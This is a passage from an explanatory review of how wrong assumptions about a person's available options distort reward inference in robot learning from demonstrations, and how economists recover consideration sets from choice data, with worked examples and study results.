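The average weights each option by the probability the learner currently assigns to it. If the learner starts with θ = 0, every option is equally probable and this is the ordinary average. The learner therefore raises the weight on features the chosen option has more of than the average option on its list, and lowers the weight on those it has less of.

Let θ* be the true weights and r* the true reward. Multiplying the step by θ* shows whether it goes in the right direction:

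β (r*(c) − average of r* over C_R)

A learner with an even start moves towards the true weights only if the chosen option has a higher true reward than the average of the assumed options. If the chosen option's true reward is below that average, the new weights point away from the true ones.

For example, suppose that a person can choose among options worth 1, 2 and 3, and picks the 3. The average is 2, so a learner with the correct list moves towards the truth. If the learner wrongly adds an option worth 10, the average rises to 4, and the same choice moves the learner away from the truth. If the added option is worth only 4, the average rises to 2.5, and the learner still moves towards the truth.

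The effect can be large. For example, a Bayesian learner with β = 1 might start with equal probability on the true reward and its exact opposite. After seeing the person pick the option worth 3, it gives the true reward a probability of 88% if its list of options is correct, and 1% if it has added the option worth 10.

The comparison with the average is exact only for a small first step. When a Bayesian learner compares the true reward with its opposite, the value of the choice must exceed a threshold that is close to the average of the list when β is small and approaches the midpoint between the best and worst options (5.5 in the example) as β grows. An excellent option that the person never had can therefore do more damage if the learner assumes that people choose reliably.

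This explains much of the difference between the classes. In the A classes, a person who never errs picks the best option on the learner's list. That option beats the average unless all the options are tied, so the first step cannot be in the wrong direction. In the B classes, the list contains something better than the person's choice, which raises the average. A B2 list also contains everything the person turned down, which lowers the average. A B3 list may contain none of the rejected options, so the person's choice can be the worst on the list, in which case its reward is certain to be below average.

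Freedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who has only two paths, both long and full of lava. The person dislikes both lava and long paths and demonstrates the path with slightly less lava. In the B2 example, the learner's list adds shorter paths with the same amount of lava. The demonstrated path then has less lava than average but is longer than average, so the learner correctly infers that the person dislikes lava but wrongly infers that they like long paths. In the B3 example, the path with more lava is missing from the list, and every alternative is shorter and has less lava. The learner concludes that the person likes both lava and long paths, the opposite of the truth. A robot with that reward would gain by staying in the lava for all 35 steps, so regret can far exceed the value of the goal.

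B2 can be nearly as bad. Freedman and colleagues note that the person's choice in B2 cannot be the worst on the learner's list if the person turned down a worse option. But it can still be below average, as in the B2 example with options worth 1, 2, 3 and 10. The problem gets worse as the learner wrongly adds more good options. Suppose the person had two paths, worth 1 and 3, and the learner adds 98 paths worth 10 each. The average is now 9.84, and the person's choice ranks 99th out of 100. If the person had only one path, it can rank last, as in B3. Such long lists are likely with a robot arm, which can take thousands of near-identical paths.

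Jonnavittula and Losey describe such a reversal for their user, who steers a robot arm carrying coffee. Suppose the user can do no better than spill 75% of the coffee, but the learner's list of options ranges from spilling none to spilling all of it. If the options are evenly spread, the average path spills 50%, so the user's best attempt is worse than the average path at keeping the cup upright. A learner that starts with even odds between "keep the cup upright" and "spill the coffee" will then favour "spill the coffee" at any β above zero.

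### Tests with people and on larger tasks

No published study appears to have repeated the five-class comparison with real people, or on tasks larger than the 2020 gridworlds. The closest evidence comes from studies in which the assumed list of options was too long.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, ran an experiment in which they knew exactly which options people had. They gave each of 149 students $25 and had them make 50 choices among products from the university bookstore, 7,450 choices in all. Each screen showed a random selection from the same ten products at random prices, and one of each student's choices was actually carried out. The researchers then estimated the students' tastes twice, once using only the products shown on each screen and once as if all ten had always been shown.

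The coefficient on price was −0.173 with the true sets and −0.054 with all ten products, so the wrong assumption made students seem less than a third as sensitive to price. The software showed a product more often when its price was high, so students bought expensive products more often than they would have if all ten had always been available. The mistake also reversed some conclusions about the products. Two that rarely appeared on the screen were more attractive than the reference product according to the true sets (coefficients of 0.368 and 0.306), but less attractive when the researchers assumed that students had always seen all ten (−1.411 and −1.447).

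The experiment mixes two of the five classes of mistake. Assuming that a student could choose from all ten products was an A2 mistake if their favourite was on the screen, and a B2 mistake if it wasn't. The size of the price error also depends on how strongly the researchers made a product's price affect its chance of appearing. They did not measure regret.

In 2020, Jonnavittula and Losey had ten students use a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks that the controls did not let them perform properly. In the coffee task, for instance, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. A learner that assumed the students could have given any demonstration learned to reproduce their flawed ones. Regret in this study was measured against the best possible behaviour under the true reward, but the gridworld study measured it against a learner that knew the true choice set, so the figures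 are not comparable.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, used larger tasks, including a maze, simulated robot arms and a real one. Their demonstrators were competent but limited by their controls. On the real arm, for example, the joystick could move only one axis at a time. The researchers argue that IRL then infers a reward that reflects the limits of the controls. Their own method rewards progress towards the goal instead of matching the demonstrator's actions, and estimates progress in states the demonstrator never visited. In a small grid, the robot could move in all eight directions, but the demonstrator could not move diagonally and went around the edge. Only the new method found the diagonal shortcut. On the real arm, it completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a robot that copied the demonstrations.

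Li and colleagues measured how quickly the robots finished, not how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones. The methods they compared also differed in more than their assumptions about the demonstrator's options, so we can't tell from the results how much of the delay came from wrong assumptions about those options.

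## Is it safer to assume that the person had too many options or too few?

Designers rarely know exactly what a person could have done, so the learner's list of options will usually include too many or too few. Freedman and colleagues (2020) suggest assuming a large set of options, while Jonnavittula and Losey (2020, revised 2021) recommend a small one that contains only what the person did and some similar or simpler alternatives.

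The evidence so far suggests that it is safer to assume too few options than too many, but only if the assumed alternatives really are worse than what the person did. A learner that assumes few alternatives also learns less from each demonstration.

The main argument for assuming a large set of options is the harm done by class B3, in which the learner's list omits some of the person's real options and includes a better one that the person never had. A list that contains every real option can't fall into B3, so a longer list makes that class rarer. Freedman and colleagues also cite the slightly negative average regret in A2, though that is weak evidence. They suggested using a large set but left testing it to future work.

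The trouble is that a longer list is also more likely to contain something better than the person could manage.

### The coffee example in numbers

In a numerical version of Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example, a trajectory can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the cup, but the user cannot spill less than 75%. Each quarter of the cup spilled loses one point under the "keep upright" reward and earns one point under the "spill" reward. The learner starts by considering the two rewards equally likely and uses β = 1. The user spills 75% every time.

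| Options the learner assumes | Probability under "keep upright" | Probability under "spill" | Belief in "keep upright" after one demonstration | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03 | 0.23 | 12% | 0.005% |
| 75% and 100% (true) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 75% only | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The learner with the long list infers that the user rejected three better ways of carrying the cup, and each further demonstration makes it more certain that the user wants to spill the coffee. The learner with the shortest list never identifies what the user wants, but it isn't misled either.

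### What each error can do if people always choose the best option

Jonnavittula and Losey proved that this pattern holds generally in the limit as β goes to infinity, where the person always picks their best option and the learner knows it. They assume that the demonstration is on the learner's list and that no two trajectories have the same reward. The demonstration then has probability 1 under any reward function that makes it the best option on the list, and probability 0 under every other reward function, which the learner therefore rules out.

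*Adding options can rule out candidate reward functions but never restore them.* If a demonstration is the best option in a long list under some reward function, it is also the best in any shorter list that contains it. A learner that overestimates the person's options therefore keeps the same candidates as a learner with the correct list, or fewer. A learner that underestimates the options keeps the same candidates or more. If all candidates start with equal probability, the first learner ends up at least as confident as the learner with the correct list, and the second ends up at most as confident.

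*Assuming too many options can rule out the true reward function.* The learner's list may contain a trajectory that is better, under the true reward function, than anything the person could do. The demonstration is then not the best option on the list, so the learner gives the true reward function a probability of 0. If some other reward function makes the demonstration the best option, such as one that favours spilling exactly three quarters of the cup, the learner becomes certain of that one instead. If no candidate does, they all get a probability of 0 and Bayes' rule gives no answer, which at least reveals that something is wrong.

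Assuming the person had too few options cannot rule out the true reward function. Under the true reward, the person's choice is the best of everything they could do, so it is also the best of any smaller set of those options that includes it. In the worst case, the learner assumes the demonstration was the only option, so every candidate reward function remains possible and the learner's belief doesn't change.

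Of the two worst cases, giving the true reward function a probability of exactly 0 is more serious than learning nothing, because no later evidence can raise that probability. A learner that has learned nothing can still ask a question or watch the person do something else. But learning nothing can still cause harm if a robot has to act, because it must then rely on its initial beliefs.

### Why the learner can't just wait and see

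A learner might avoid the problem by watching until the person has shown everything they can do, and Jonnavittula and Losey calculated how long that could take. The wait could be long because people demonstrate what they want the robot to copy, so they seldom show their worst options. Seeing those options would make the usual demonstration look good by comparison.

Scale the rewards of the person's options so that the worst is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The worst option is most likely to appear when only one option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. Its probability is then 1 / (exp(β) + |C_H| − 1), where |C_H| is the number of options. The chance of seeing it at least once in N demonstrations is therefore at most

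1 − [1 − 1 / (exp(β) + |C_H| − 1)]^N

Suppose the coffee user can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β = 5. The probability of flipping is then 1 / 149.4, or 0.67%, in each demonstration. The chance that the demonstrations reveal the option to flip is at most 29% with fifty demonstrations and about 3% with five. These probabilities depend heavily on β. At β = 1, the same user would have a 96% chance of flipping the cup at least once in ten demonstrations.

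Freedman and colleagues also suggest, but leave for future work, that the robot could check its list of options with the person when a demonstration looks implausible given that list.

### Building a short list from the demonstrations

Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate the alternatives. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Collect the demonstrations and put them on the list C_R.
2. Alter each demonstration to produce versions that a less careful or less skilled user might have given.
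3. Add these versions to C_R.
4. Update the learner's belief with the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule, summing only over this list.

The second step uses three kinds of alteration. *Noisy* versions imitate small slips of the hand. The algorithm randomly bends the demonstrated path ξ into ξ′ = ξ + Aσ, where σ is random noise and A sets the shape of the bend.

*Sparser* versions imitate a user who puts in less effort. Let U be a sequence of joystick inputs and g(U) the trajectory it produces. The algorithm looks for the inputs that minimise

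‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

The first term keeps the new trajectory close to the demonstration, the second penalises the total input, and λ sets the balance between them.

*Steadier* versions imitate a user who holds the joystick still instead of constantly adjusting it. Here the second term becomes λ Σ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖², which penalises changes in the input from one moment to the next.

In the coffee task, the user works hard to keep the cup from tipping over. The altered versions of the demonstration leave out some of that effort and spill more. The demonstration is therefore the most upright trajectory on the list, so the learner infers that the user wants the cup upright.

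### The simulations and the user study

The researchers first tested the algorithm on simulated people in four environments. In one, the person steered a point around lava but could see only a short distance. Two others involved balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and the person could change their input only every so often. In the last, three race cars moved at once and the person could steer only one at a time. The researchers wrote a small set of candidate rewards for each environment and varied how reliably the person chose well.

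The experiment compared four learners. One knew the simulated person's true options, one assumed that any demonstration was possible, one used only noisy alternatives, and one used the full algorithm. The full algorithm recovered what the person wanted even though the demonstrations were flawed. The learner that assumed any demonstration was possible was more confident than the learner that knew the true options, while the other two, which had short lists of options, were less confident than it.

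In the study with ten students, each student demonstrated each task three to five times. One task was carrying coffee. In another, the students dropped rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, using controls that could not rotate the arm around the obstacle. In the third, they stacked a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion.

The full algorithm estimated the reward weights more accurately than the other two methods, and the robot's behaviour had lower regret relative to the best trajectory under the true reward. The students also rated the full algorithm higher than both alternatives (p < 0.01).

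The most informative comparison is with noisy alternatives. That method also used a short list but did worse, so the choice of alternatives mattered as well as their number.

There is still little evidence. The students had an average age of 22 and came from one university, while the method is meant for people who find robots hard to control, including elderly people and people with physical disabilities. The researchers built the limitations into the controls, so the study does not show how well sparser and steadier inputs represent what such users can do. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that the settings for generating alternatives need tuning and the right values may depend on the environment.

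### How the two recommendations fit together

Because class B3 combines two mistakes, a designer can avoid it by ruling out either one.

One way to list the person's options is to include everything they could have done, as Freedman and colleagues suggest. This gives case A2 if the person could reach the best option on the list, and B2 if they couldn't. The other way is to include only things the person could have done. If this list (C_R) is a proper subset of the person's real options (C_H) and contains the choice of a person who always picks the best option, the case is always A1, because nothing on the list can beat that choice. Average regret in the gridworlds was much lower in A1 than in B2, so the second way is better if the designer can manage it.

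An algorithm that generates alternatives may invent a trajectory that the person could not have produced. The case is then A3 if the demonstration is still the best option, and B3 if the invented trajectory is better. This risk is higher for noisy versions because the algorithm bends the path directly, without using the joystick controls, so a random bend could level the cup in a way that the joystick does not allow. The sparser and steadier versions come from joystick inputs, though a particular user may still lack the skill to give them.

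A short list can be worse than a long one. Suppose the learner in the coffee example compares the 75% spill only with a perfect trajectory that spills nothing. Its belief in "keep upright" falls to 5%, compared with 12% when it assumed all five options, because the long list included one trajectory that was worse than the user's. A short list is safer when its alternatives are worse than the demonstration under the person's true reward. The learner has no access to that reward, so it has to assume that careless versions of a demonstration are usually worse.

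### Which error makes the learner overconfident?

In the gridworlds, short lists tended to make the learner overconfident and long ones underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey found the reverse in both their proof and their simulations.

Both findings are possible, because the proof covers only the limit of perfect choice. At a finite β, an extra option can raise or lower confidence. Suppose two candidate reward functions, θ₁ and θ₂, start out equally likely, β = 1, and the person chooses option c. The table shows how much better c is than each other option.

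| Rival | Advantage of c under θ₁ | Advantage of c under θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| b | +1 | −1 |
| d | +1 | +3 |
| e | +3 | −1 |

If the list contains only c and b, the choice has probability 0.73 under θ₁ and 0.27 under θ₂, so belief in θ₁ rises to 73%. If the learner adds d, the probabilities become 0.576 and 0.265, and belief in θ₁ rises to only 68%. If it adds e instead, belief in θ₁ rises to 82%.

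Option d is worse than c under both reward functions, so a person who never errs would not choose it. But at β = 1 the model allows for mistakes, and choosing d is a fairly likely mistake under θ₁. Option d adds exp(−1) = 0.37 to the denominator under θ₁ and only exp(−3) = 0.05 under θ₂, which makes the choice of c less likely under θ₁, the leading hypothesis. As β grows, both terms shrink towards zero, and at β = 5 belief in θ₁ is 99.3% with or without d.

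The example does not explain why either paper got the signs it did.

### When a sample of the options is enough

Economists have a much older result about short lists. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) considers people choosing a home from more dwellings than a computer of the time could handle. It shows that a researcher can estimate the weights from a sample of the dwellings, as long as people choose according to the Boltzmann formula, which economists call the *logit* model. With the right correction, the estimate is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the true weights as the number of observed choices grows.

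Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, set out a short derivation. Let D be the sampled list, which always includes the person's choice, and let q(D | c) be the probability that the researcher draws D when the person chose c. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person chose c, given that the researcher ended up with D:

P(c | D, θ) = q(D | c) exp(β r(c)) / Σ q(D | c′) exp(β r(c′))

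The sum runs only over the options in D. The sum over the full choice set cancelled because it was the same for every option. This again uses the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

McFadden's correction consists of the q terms. It requires *positive conditioning*, which means that the researcher could have drawn D whichever of its options the person chose. If the researcher was also equally likely to draw D in each case, which McFadden called *uniform conditioning*, the q terms cancel too, and the researcher can use the ordinary formula on the short list. Uniform conditioning holds, for example, if the person has ten options and the researcher lists the chosen one plus two of the other nine at random. The probability of any particular list is then 1/36, whichever of its three options the person chose.

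This guarantee does not hold for a biased sample. Suppose a diner likes three soups equally, one mild, one medium and one very salty, and orders each a third of the time. For each order, a researcher lists the soup the diner chose and a saltier one, if there is one. Whenever the list contains two soups, the diner has chosen the less salty one, so the researcher concludes that the diner hates salt, even though every soup listed was available. If the researcher had instead picked the second soup at random from the other two, the diner would have chosen the less salty one half the time, and the researcher would correctly have found no preference.

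Jonnavittula and Losey's generated lists are biased in this sense. If the user had given the sparser trajectory, the algorithm would have generated even sparser alternatives, and the original demonstration would probably not have been on the list. In the extreme case where only the actual demonstration could have led to D, the corrected formula gives it a probability of 1 under every reward function, so the learner should not update. The algorithm's conclusions therefore come from its assumption that people prefer their demonstrations to the careless versions. If somebody would have been just as happy with a steadier path, the algorithm will still infer that they prefer the one they demonstrated, much as the diner seemed to hate salt.

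Their own guarantee still holds because it applies to people who never make mistakes and never face a tie. The best option in a set is also the best in any subset that contains it, however the designer picked the subset. When people do make mistakes, how the designer picks the alternatives matters.

Even specialists have missed this condition. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, stated that a list gives consistent estimates as long as it contains only options the person really had. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"*, pointed out that this is not always true, and the three economists published a correction the same year. They give the example of a shopper who buys product 1 and then product 2. A researcher might compare that sequence with every sequence of the two products, including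 buying product 1 twice. But if the shopper had bought product 1 twice, the researcher's list would not have included product 2, so that sequence does not belong in the comparison. The error made little difference in their simulations.

McFadden's result also requires the sample to come from the options the person really had. If a robot samples at random from everything its arm can do, then with enough samples it will reach the same answer as a robot that uses the whole list, including the same mistake about the coffee. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, studied sampling approximations for robots, which have too many possible trajectories to sum over. They note that sampling assumes the robot knows the space of possible trajectories.

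They also examined methods that drop the sum altogether. A list with one option leaves the learner's belief unchanged, but dropping the sum can mislead the learner, because it then favours whichever reward function gives the demonstration the higher reward. In their example, a robot has to find out whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically, and the "horizontal" reward function gives lower rewards at every angle. As β grows, a robot that ignores the sum always learns "vertical", even when the person shows it a horizontal cup.

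### Simulations that measure both errors

Economists have measured the error from assuming too many options more thoroughly than roboticists have. Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from at most five options, then estimated their preference weight as if everyone always had all five. The true weight was 2. The estimate was 0.22 too low when 10% of people had only four options, and 1.14 too low, more than half the true value, when 30% had only two. In another set of simulations, 10% of people lacked their favourite option, and the error grew from 0.35 to 0.74 as the favourite became better relative to the second best. In all of these cases, the mistake weakened the inferred preference but did not reverse it.

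In *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, Guevara (2026) simulated the effects of assuming too many options and of assuming too few. Each of 1,000 simulated people considered 10 of 100 options, and Guevara estimated the ratio between two weights.

| Assumed options | Average error in the ratio |
|---|---|
| All 100 | +32% |
| The true 10 | +0.8% |
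| Those chosen on six occasions, stable conditions | +4.6% |
| Those chosen on six occasions, changing conditions | −13% |

The lists of past choices were too short, usually containing only two to five of the ten options. When the options' features stayed the same, the 4.6% error was small enough to be due to chance. When the features changed between occasions, the lists no longer satisfied McFadden's condition, even approximately. The error was then clear, but less than half as large as the error from assuming all 100 options.

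In stable conditions, short lists also shrank the weights. The first came out at 0.185 instead of 0.5, although its ratio to the second was nearly right. A learner with such a list would learn roughly how the person trades one feature off against another but would underestimate how consistently they choose. These results come from one simulated market, so the 32% and 13% are not general estimates of the two errors.

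### Later methods that use worse alternatives

Losey's group has continued to compare what the person did with similar alternatives. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains a reward model to score a person's demonstration, correction or preference above noisy variations of it. The method assumes that people's inputs are intentional improvements.

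In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) treat nearby actions as ones the person may have meant to take, rather than ones the person rejected. Their robot learns how to act without learning a reward function. The designer sets how far the robot may depart from each demonstrated action, with a small radius for experts and a larger one for beginners. Sagheb and Losey proved that a larger radius leads to simpler behaviour that may differ more from what the person showed. In tests with data from 20 human demonstrators, including an air hockey task, the method learned more effective behaviour than existing methods. The designer still has to judge how skilled the person is, which is the same judgement that determines how long a list of options should be.

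Recent work on large reward models avoids part of the problem by having people label the bad alternatives. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) started with a model that predicts a robot's progress on a task from video. They adapted it with failures from four sources: people guiding the arm by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of human hands, and simulation. They then used each version to train a robot on three tasks, with 20 test trials per task. Average success was 40% with the original reward model and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted ones. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best average, but the cheaper sources came close.

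Many of these failures were never options for anyone demonstrating the task on the robot, and human hands cannot produce the arm's movements. That does no harm here because a person, or the software in simulation, scored each failure by how much of the task it completed. The learner did not have to infer that a failure was worse because nobody had chosen it.

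## Can the options a person considered be recovered from their choices?

A learner that does not know which options a person considered generally cannot infer both those options and the person's reward function from choices alone. Suppose someone chooses between a and b many times and picks a 70% of the time. They may see both options every time and lean towards a. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the reward of a is then higher than that of b by ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. Or they may always see a, notice b only 30% of the time, and take b whenever they notice it, which means they prefer b. More data of the same kind will not help the learner distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same choices.

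Many other explanations also fit the data. If the person notices b with probability w and then chooses it with probability p, they choose b with probability wp, so any values of w and p with wp = 0.3 fit.

| Chance of noticing b | Chance of choosing b once noticed | Reward of a minus reward of b |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | +0.85 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 75% | −1.10 |
| 33% | 90% | −2.20 |
| 30% | 100% | −∞ |

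### Manski's two-stage model

The economist Charles Manski gave this problem its standard form in 1977. A person first arrives at a choice set C, then chooses from it:

P(c) = Σ P(C) P(c | C)

The sum runs over every set of options the person might have had. In the example there are two, {a} and {a, b}, and the formula reduces to wp. Economists call C a *consideration set* when it is limited to the options the person has in mind.

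The model requires a lot of computation because n options have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 31 for five options, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Guevara calls the full model intractable for problems such as route choice.

Recovering the options people considered also requires strong assumptions. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, proved that without restrictions on attention, the random consideration model fits any choice data, even if attention is independent of preference. Whatever share of people chose an option, a researcher can say that they considered only that option, which would explain their choice whatever their preferences.

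A common way to reduce both problems is to assume that people notice each option independently, with a fixed probability for each. Ten options then need ten attention probabilities instead of about a thousand. But the assumption fails if, say, a shopper who notices one cereal also notices its neighbours on the shelf.

Accurate predictions do not show that a model has separated attention from preference. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) found that a model defined entirely by a distribution over consideration sets can predict purchases well.

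### Assuming only a minimum number of options

The most cautious approach yields a range of answers rather than a single one. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, the car insurance study by Barseghyan, Coughlin, Molinari and Teitelbaum, assumes only that everyone considered at least κ options, where κ is known and is at least two. The options a person considers may depend on their preferences in any way.

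A person who chose their fourth-favourite option must have overlooked their top three. If there are five options and everyone considered at least three, nobody can have overlooked more than two, so everyone chose one of their three favourites. In general, if there are n options and everyone considers at least κ, each person chooses one of their n − κ + 1 favourites. The researcher can rule out any distribution of tastes that could not have produced the observed choices under any pattern of attention that meets this minimum. If κ = 1, no distribution can be ruled out.

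Economists call this *partial identification*. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting with what the data imply on their own, then adding assumptions and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

In the insurance data, households' choices were consistent with low risk aversion, and with at least a quarter of households being effectively indifferent to risk, provided that many had considered only some of the deductibles. Some earlier studies of risky choices had reported risk aversion that seemed implausibly high.

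### Changing the value of an option, or the attention it gets

A researcher who can change the options can learn more. Suppose the researcher pays people to choose b and raises the payment until almost everyone who notices b takes it. If the share choosing b levels off at 40%, only about 40% of people notice it. Without the payment, 30% chose b, so people who noticed it chose it about 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% of the time and preferred it to a. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* makes this point about large subsidies. The reasoning fails if the payment draws attention to b.

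Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, used differences in insurance prices to separate attention from preference. When cover is cheap enough, everyone prefers the most generous policy, and when it is expensive enough, everyone prefers the least generous. At prices in between, for any two policies, people above a certain level of risk aversion prefer the safer one and people below it prefer the other. Because preferences are restricted in this way, the researchers could attribute the remaining patterns in people's choices to attention.

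They applied the method to households' choices of deductible for car collision, other car damage and home insurance. Households were strongly risk averse on average but considered high coverage less often than low coverage. The study that assumed only a minimum number of options found low risk aversion. The two studies also analysed different sets of insurance choices, so their assumptions may not explain the whole difference.

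The researchers also found support for a model in which attention depends on preference. In that model, people indifferent to risk considered each of the safer policies 15% less often than extremely risk-averse people. An analyst using a method that assumes attention is independent of preference would misread this pattern.

*Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (Barseghyan and Molinari, 2023) compares the same household's choices of deductible in two kinds of car insurance, which together offered 30 combinations. The method assumes that a household has the same attitude to risk in both, so price differences between the two help to separate attention from preference.

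Another approach is to change attention without changing preference, for example by advertising. Suppose an advert for b raises its share of choices from 30% to 45%. If the advert did not change anyone's tastes, the number of people who notice b must have risen by half. Even if everyone notices b after the advert, those who notice it must choose it at least 45% of the time. The reward of a can therefore exceed that of b by at most ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20, instead of 0.85. If b's share had risen to 60%, people who notice b would have to prefer it. But an advert that makes people like b more could also produce these figures.

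### Watching the same people more than once

Repeated choices help separate what people prefer from what they notice, provided each person's consideration set stays the same. Suppose a third of people always notice b and choose it 90% of the time, while the rest never notice it. Then b gets 30% of the choices overall, the same share as if everyone noticed both options and chose b 30% of the time. But in the first case, 90% of the people who chose b once will choose it again, compared with only 30% in the second. The repeat rate therefore gives the preference for b among people who notice it, and dividing b's overall share by that rate gives the fraction of people who notice b.

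Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, extended this idea to many options and unknown sets. Their main proof requires at least three choices per person and makes four assumptions:

- The person's choice set does not change.
- Given that set, the person's tastes vary independently from one occasion to the next.
- The person has some chance of choosing every option in the set.
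- Different sets produce sufficiently different patterns of choice.

Three choices can be enough if each possible choice set contains the one before it. For instance, a cyclist can reach every restaurant that a pedestrian can, and a driver can reach all of those and more. If any combination of the n options might be someone's choice set, 2n + 1 choices per person are enough, or 11 choices for five options.

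The method relies heavily on the second assumption. A household that buys Kellogg's cereal every week may never think of other brands, or it may have compared them all and have a lasting preference for Kellogg's. The method lets tastes differ between groups with different choice sets, but within each group it assumes that a household's tastes are drawn independently on each trip. It will therefore tend to mistake a lasting preference for a small choice set.

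Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to American cereal purchases from 2016 to 2018. They had three consecutive purchases, mostly a week apart, from each of 47,509 households. They grouped the products into five brands: Kellogg's, General Mills, Quaker, store brands and all others. They estimated that about 40% of households considered all five and 16% considered only one. About 58% considered Quaker, compared with about 80% for each of the others.

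They then estimated how strongly price affected choices. A more negative coefficient means greater sensitivity to price.

| Households | Price coefficient |
|---|---|
| Everyone, assuming that they all considered five brands | −16.11 |
| Those estimated to have considered all five | −5.84 |
| Those estimated to have considered all but Quaker | −56.46 |

The usual assumption made the first group look almost three times as sensitive to price as the new method did, and made the second group look less than a third as sensitive as the new method did. In the largest market, the usual assumption implied that a 1% rise in Quaker's price would cut its sales by 2.4%, while the new method's estimate was 0.7%.

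These figures depend on having found the right sets, which takes a lot of data. In one group of simulations, each of the five true sets contained the one before it. The method found all five in 29% of trials with 2,000 households and in 93.5% with 50,000. The researchers also left open how to calculate the uncertainty that comes from estimating the sets.

### Asymmetric responses to prices

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), whose bookstore experiment was described earlier, try to infer attention from how demand responds to prices. If people consider every product and follow the Boltzmann formula, with the same sensitivity to price for each product, then raising the price of product 1 increases sales of product 2 by as much as the same rise in product 2's price would increase sales of product 1. This is because both effects are proportional to the two market shares multiplied together.

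Attention can break this symmetry. Suppose half of an insurer's customers compare it with a rival, and those who do are equally likely to choose either. With a price coefficient of −1 per dollar, a small increase in the rival's price raises the insurer's market share by 12.5 percentage points per dollar. A small increase in the insurer's own price shifts the same share to the rival, but it may also prompt more customers to compare. If the share who compare rises by 20 points per dollar, half of these additional customers will switch, and the rival will gain 22.5 points per dollar in total. Dividing the extra 10 points by the rival's market share of 25% gives the proportional growth in the share who compare, which is 40% per dollar.

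*Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* points out two limits of this test. Responses can be asymmetric even when everyone considers every product, if money left over is worth more to people who choose one product than to those who choose another. Symmetry is also not evidence that people considered every product, because responses can be symmetric when people overlook some, as long as prices do not affect what they notice.

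### Reversals that reveal attention

Some methods start from a rule about attention rather than a formula for choice. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay assume that removing an option the person had not noticed does not change which options they consider.

For example, a diner orders salad from a menu of soup, salad and pie. When the restaurant takes pie off the menu, the diner orders soup. Someone who considered every option and had fixed preferences would not do this. Under the rule, the diner must have noticed the pie, because removing it changed their order. They chose salad over it, so they prefer salad to pie. These choices do not show whether they prefer soup or salad, because they may have overlooked the soup on the first menu or the salad on the second.

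These conclusions need only a weak assumption, but they also need a reversal, meaning that the diner's order changes when an unchosen dish is removed. If that never happens, we can't use the assumption to tell which dishes the diner noticed and turned down, because the orders would look the same if they had noticed only the dish they chose.

*A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) adapted this approach to populations with varied tastes. The method assumes that removing an option from the menu doesn't make any consideration set without that option less likely, and that the distribution of preferences stays the same across menus. It needs data from several menus, but not every possible one.

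### An experiment that made options harder to consider

*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* reports a 2018 online experiment in which Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues tested several models of attention. The 2,135 participants made 12,297 choices among lotteries. Each menu contained a default of 12 tokens for certain and some of five lotteries, and the menus covered every possible combination of the lotteries across participants. Participants faced the same menu three times, with a different amount of calculation needed each time to find out a lottery's prizes. The calculation was long, shorter or almost absent, and the default never needed any.

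The researchers measure attention by how often people take the default, assuming that people take it only when they have not considered any of the lotteries. So if 20% take the default when the menu has only one lottery, 20% did not consider that lottery. Repeating this for every menu gives the probability of each consideration set, provided that the model of attention is correct. The method also assumes that attention is independent of preference and that everyone prefers every lottery to the default. Very cautious people might not, since the researchers calculate that someone with strong risk aversion would rank the default of 12 tokens above all but one of the lotteries.

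The difficulty of the arithmetic should not change which lotteries a person prefers, so a good method should find the same preferences at all three levels of difficulty. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that preferences were the same across levels for the model in which everyone considers every option (p < 0.002). They could not reject it for a model in which each consideration set has its own attractiveness and people are more likely to use the more attractive sets (p = 0.66).

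The model with full attention fitted the choices well both when the arithmetic was hardest and when it was easiest, but with different estimated preferences in each case. A researcher who had seen only one level of difficulty would have had no reason to doubt the result.

The researchers estimated that limited attention may have led 24% of people to make a worse choice when the arithmetic was hardest, 17% at the middle level and 4% when it was easiest. These estimates also assume a particular formula for attitudes to risk.

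At two of the three levels of arithmetic difficulty, the researchers rejected the simpler assumption that people notice each lottery independently. They could not reject it at the hardest level.

### Which options come to mind

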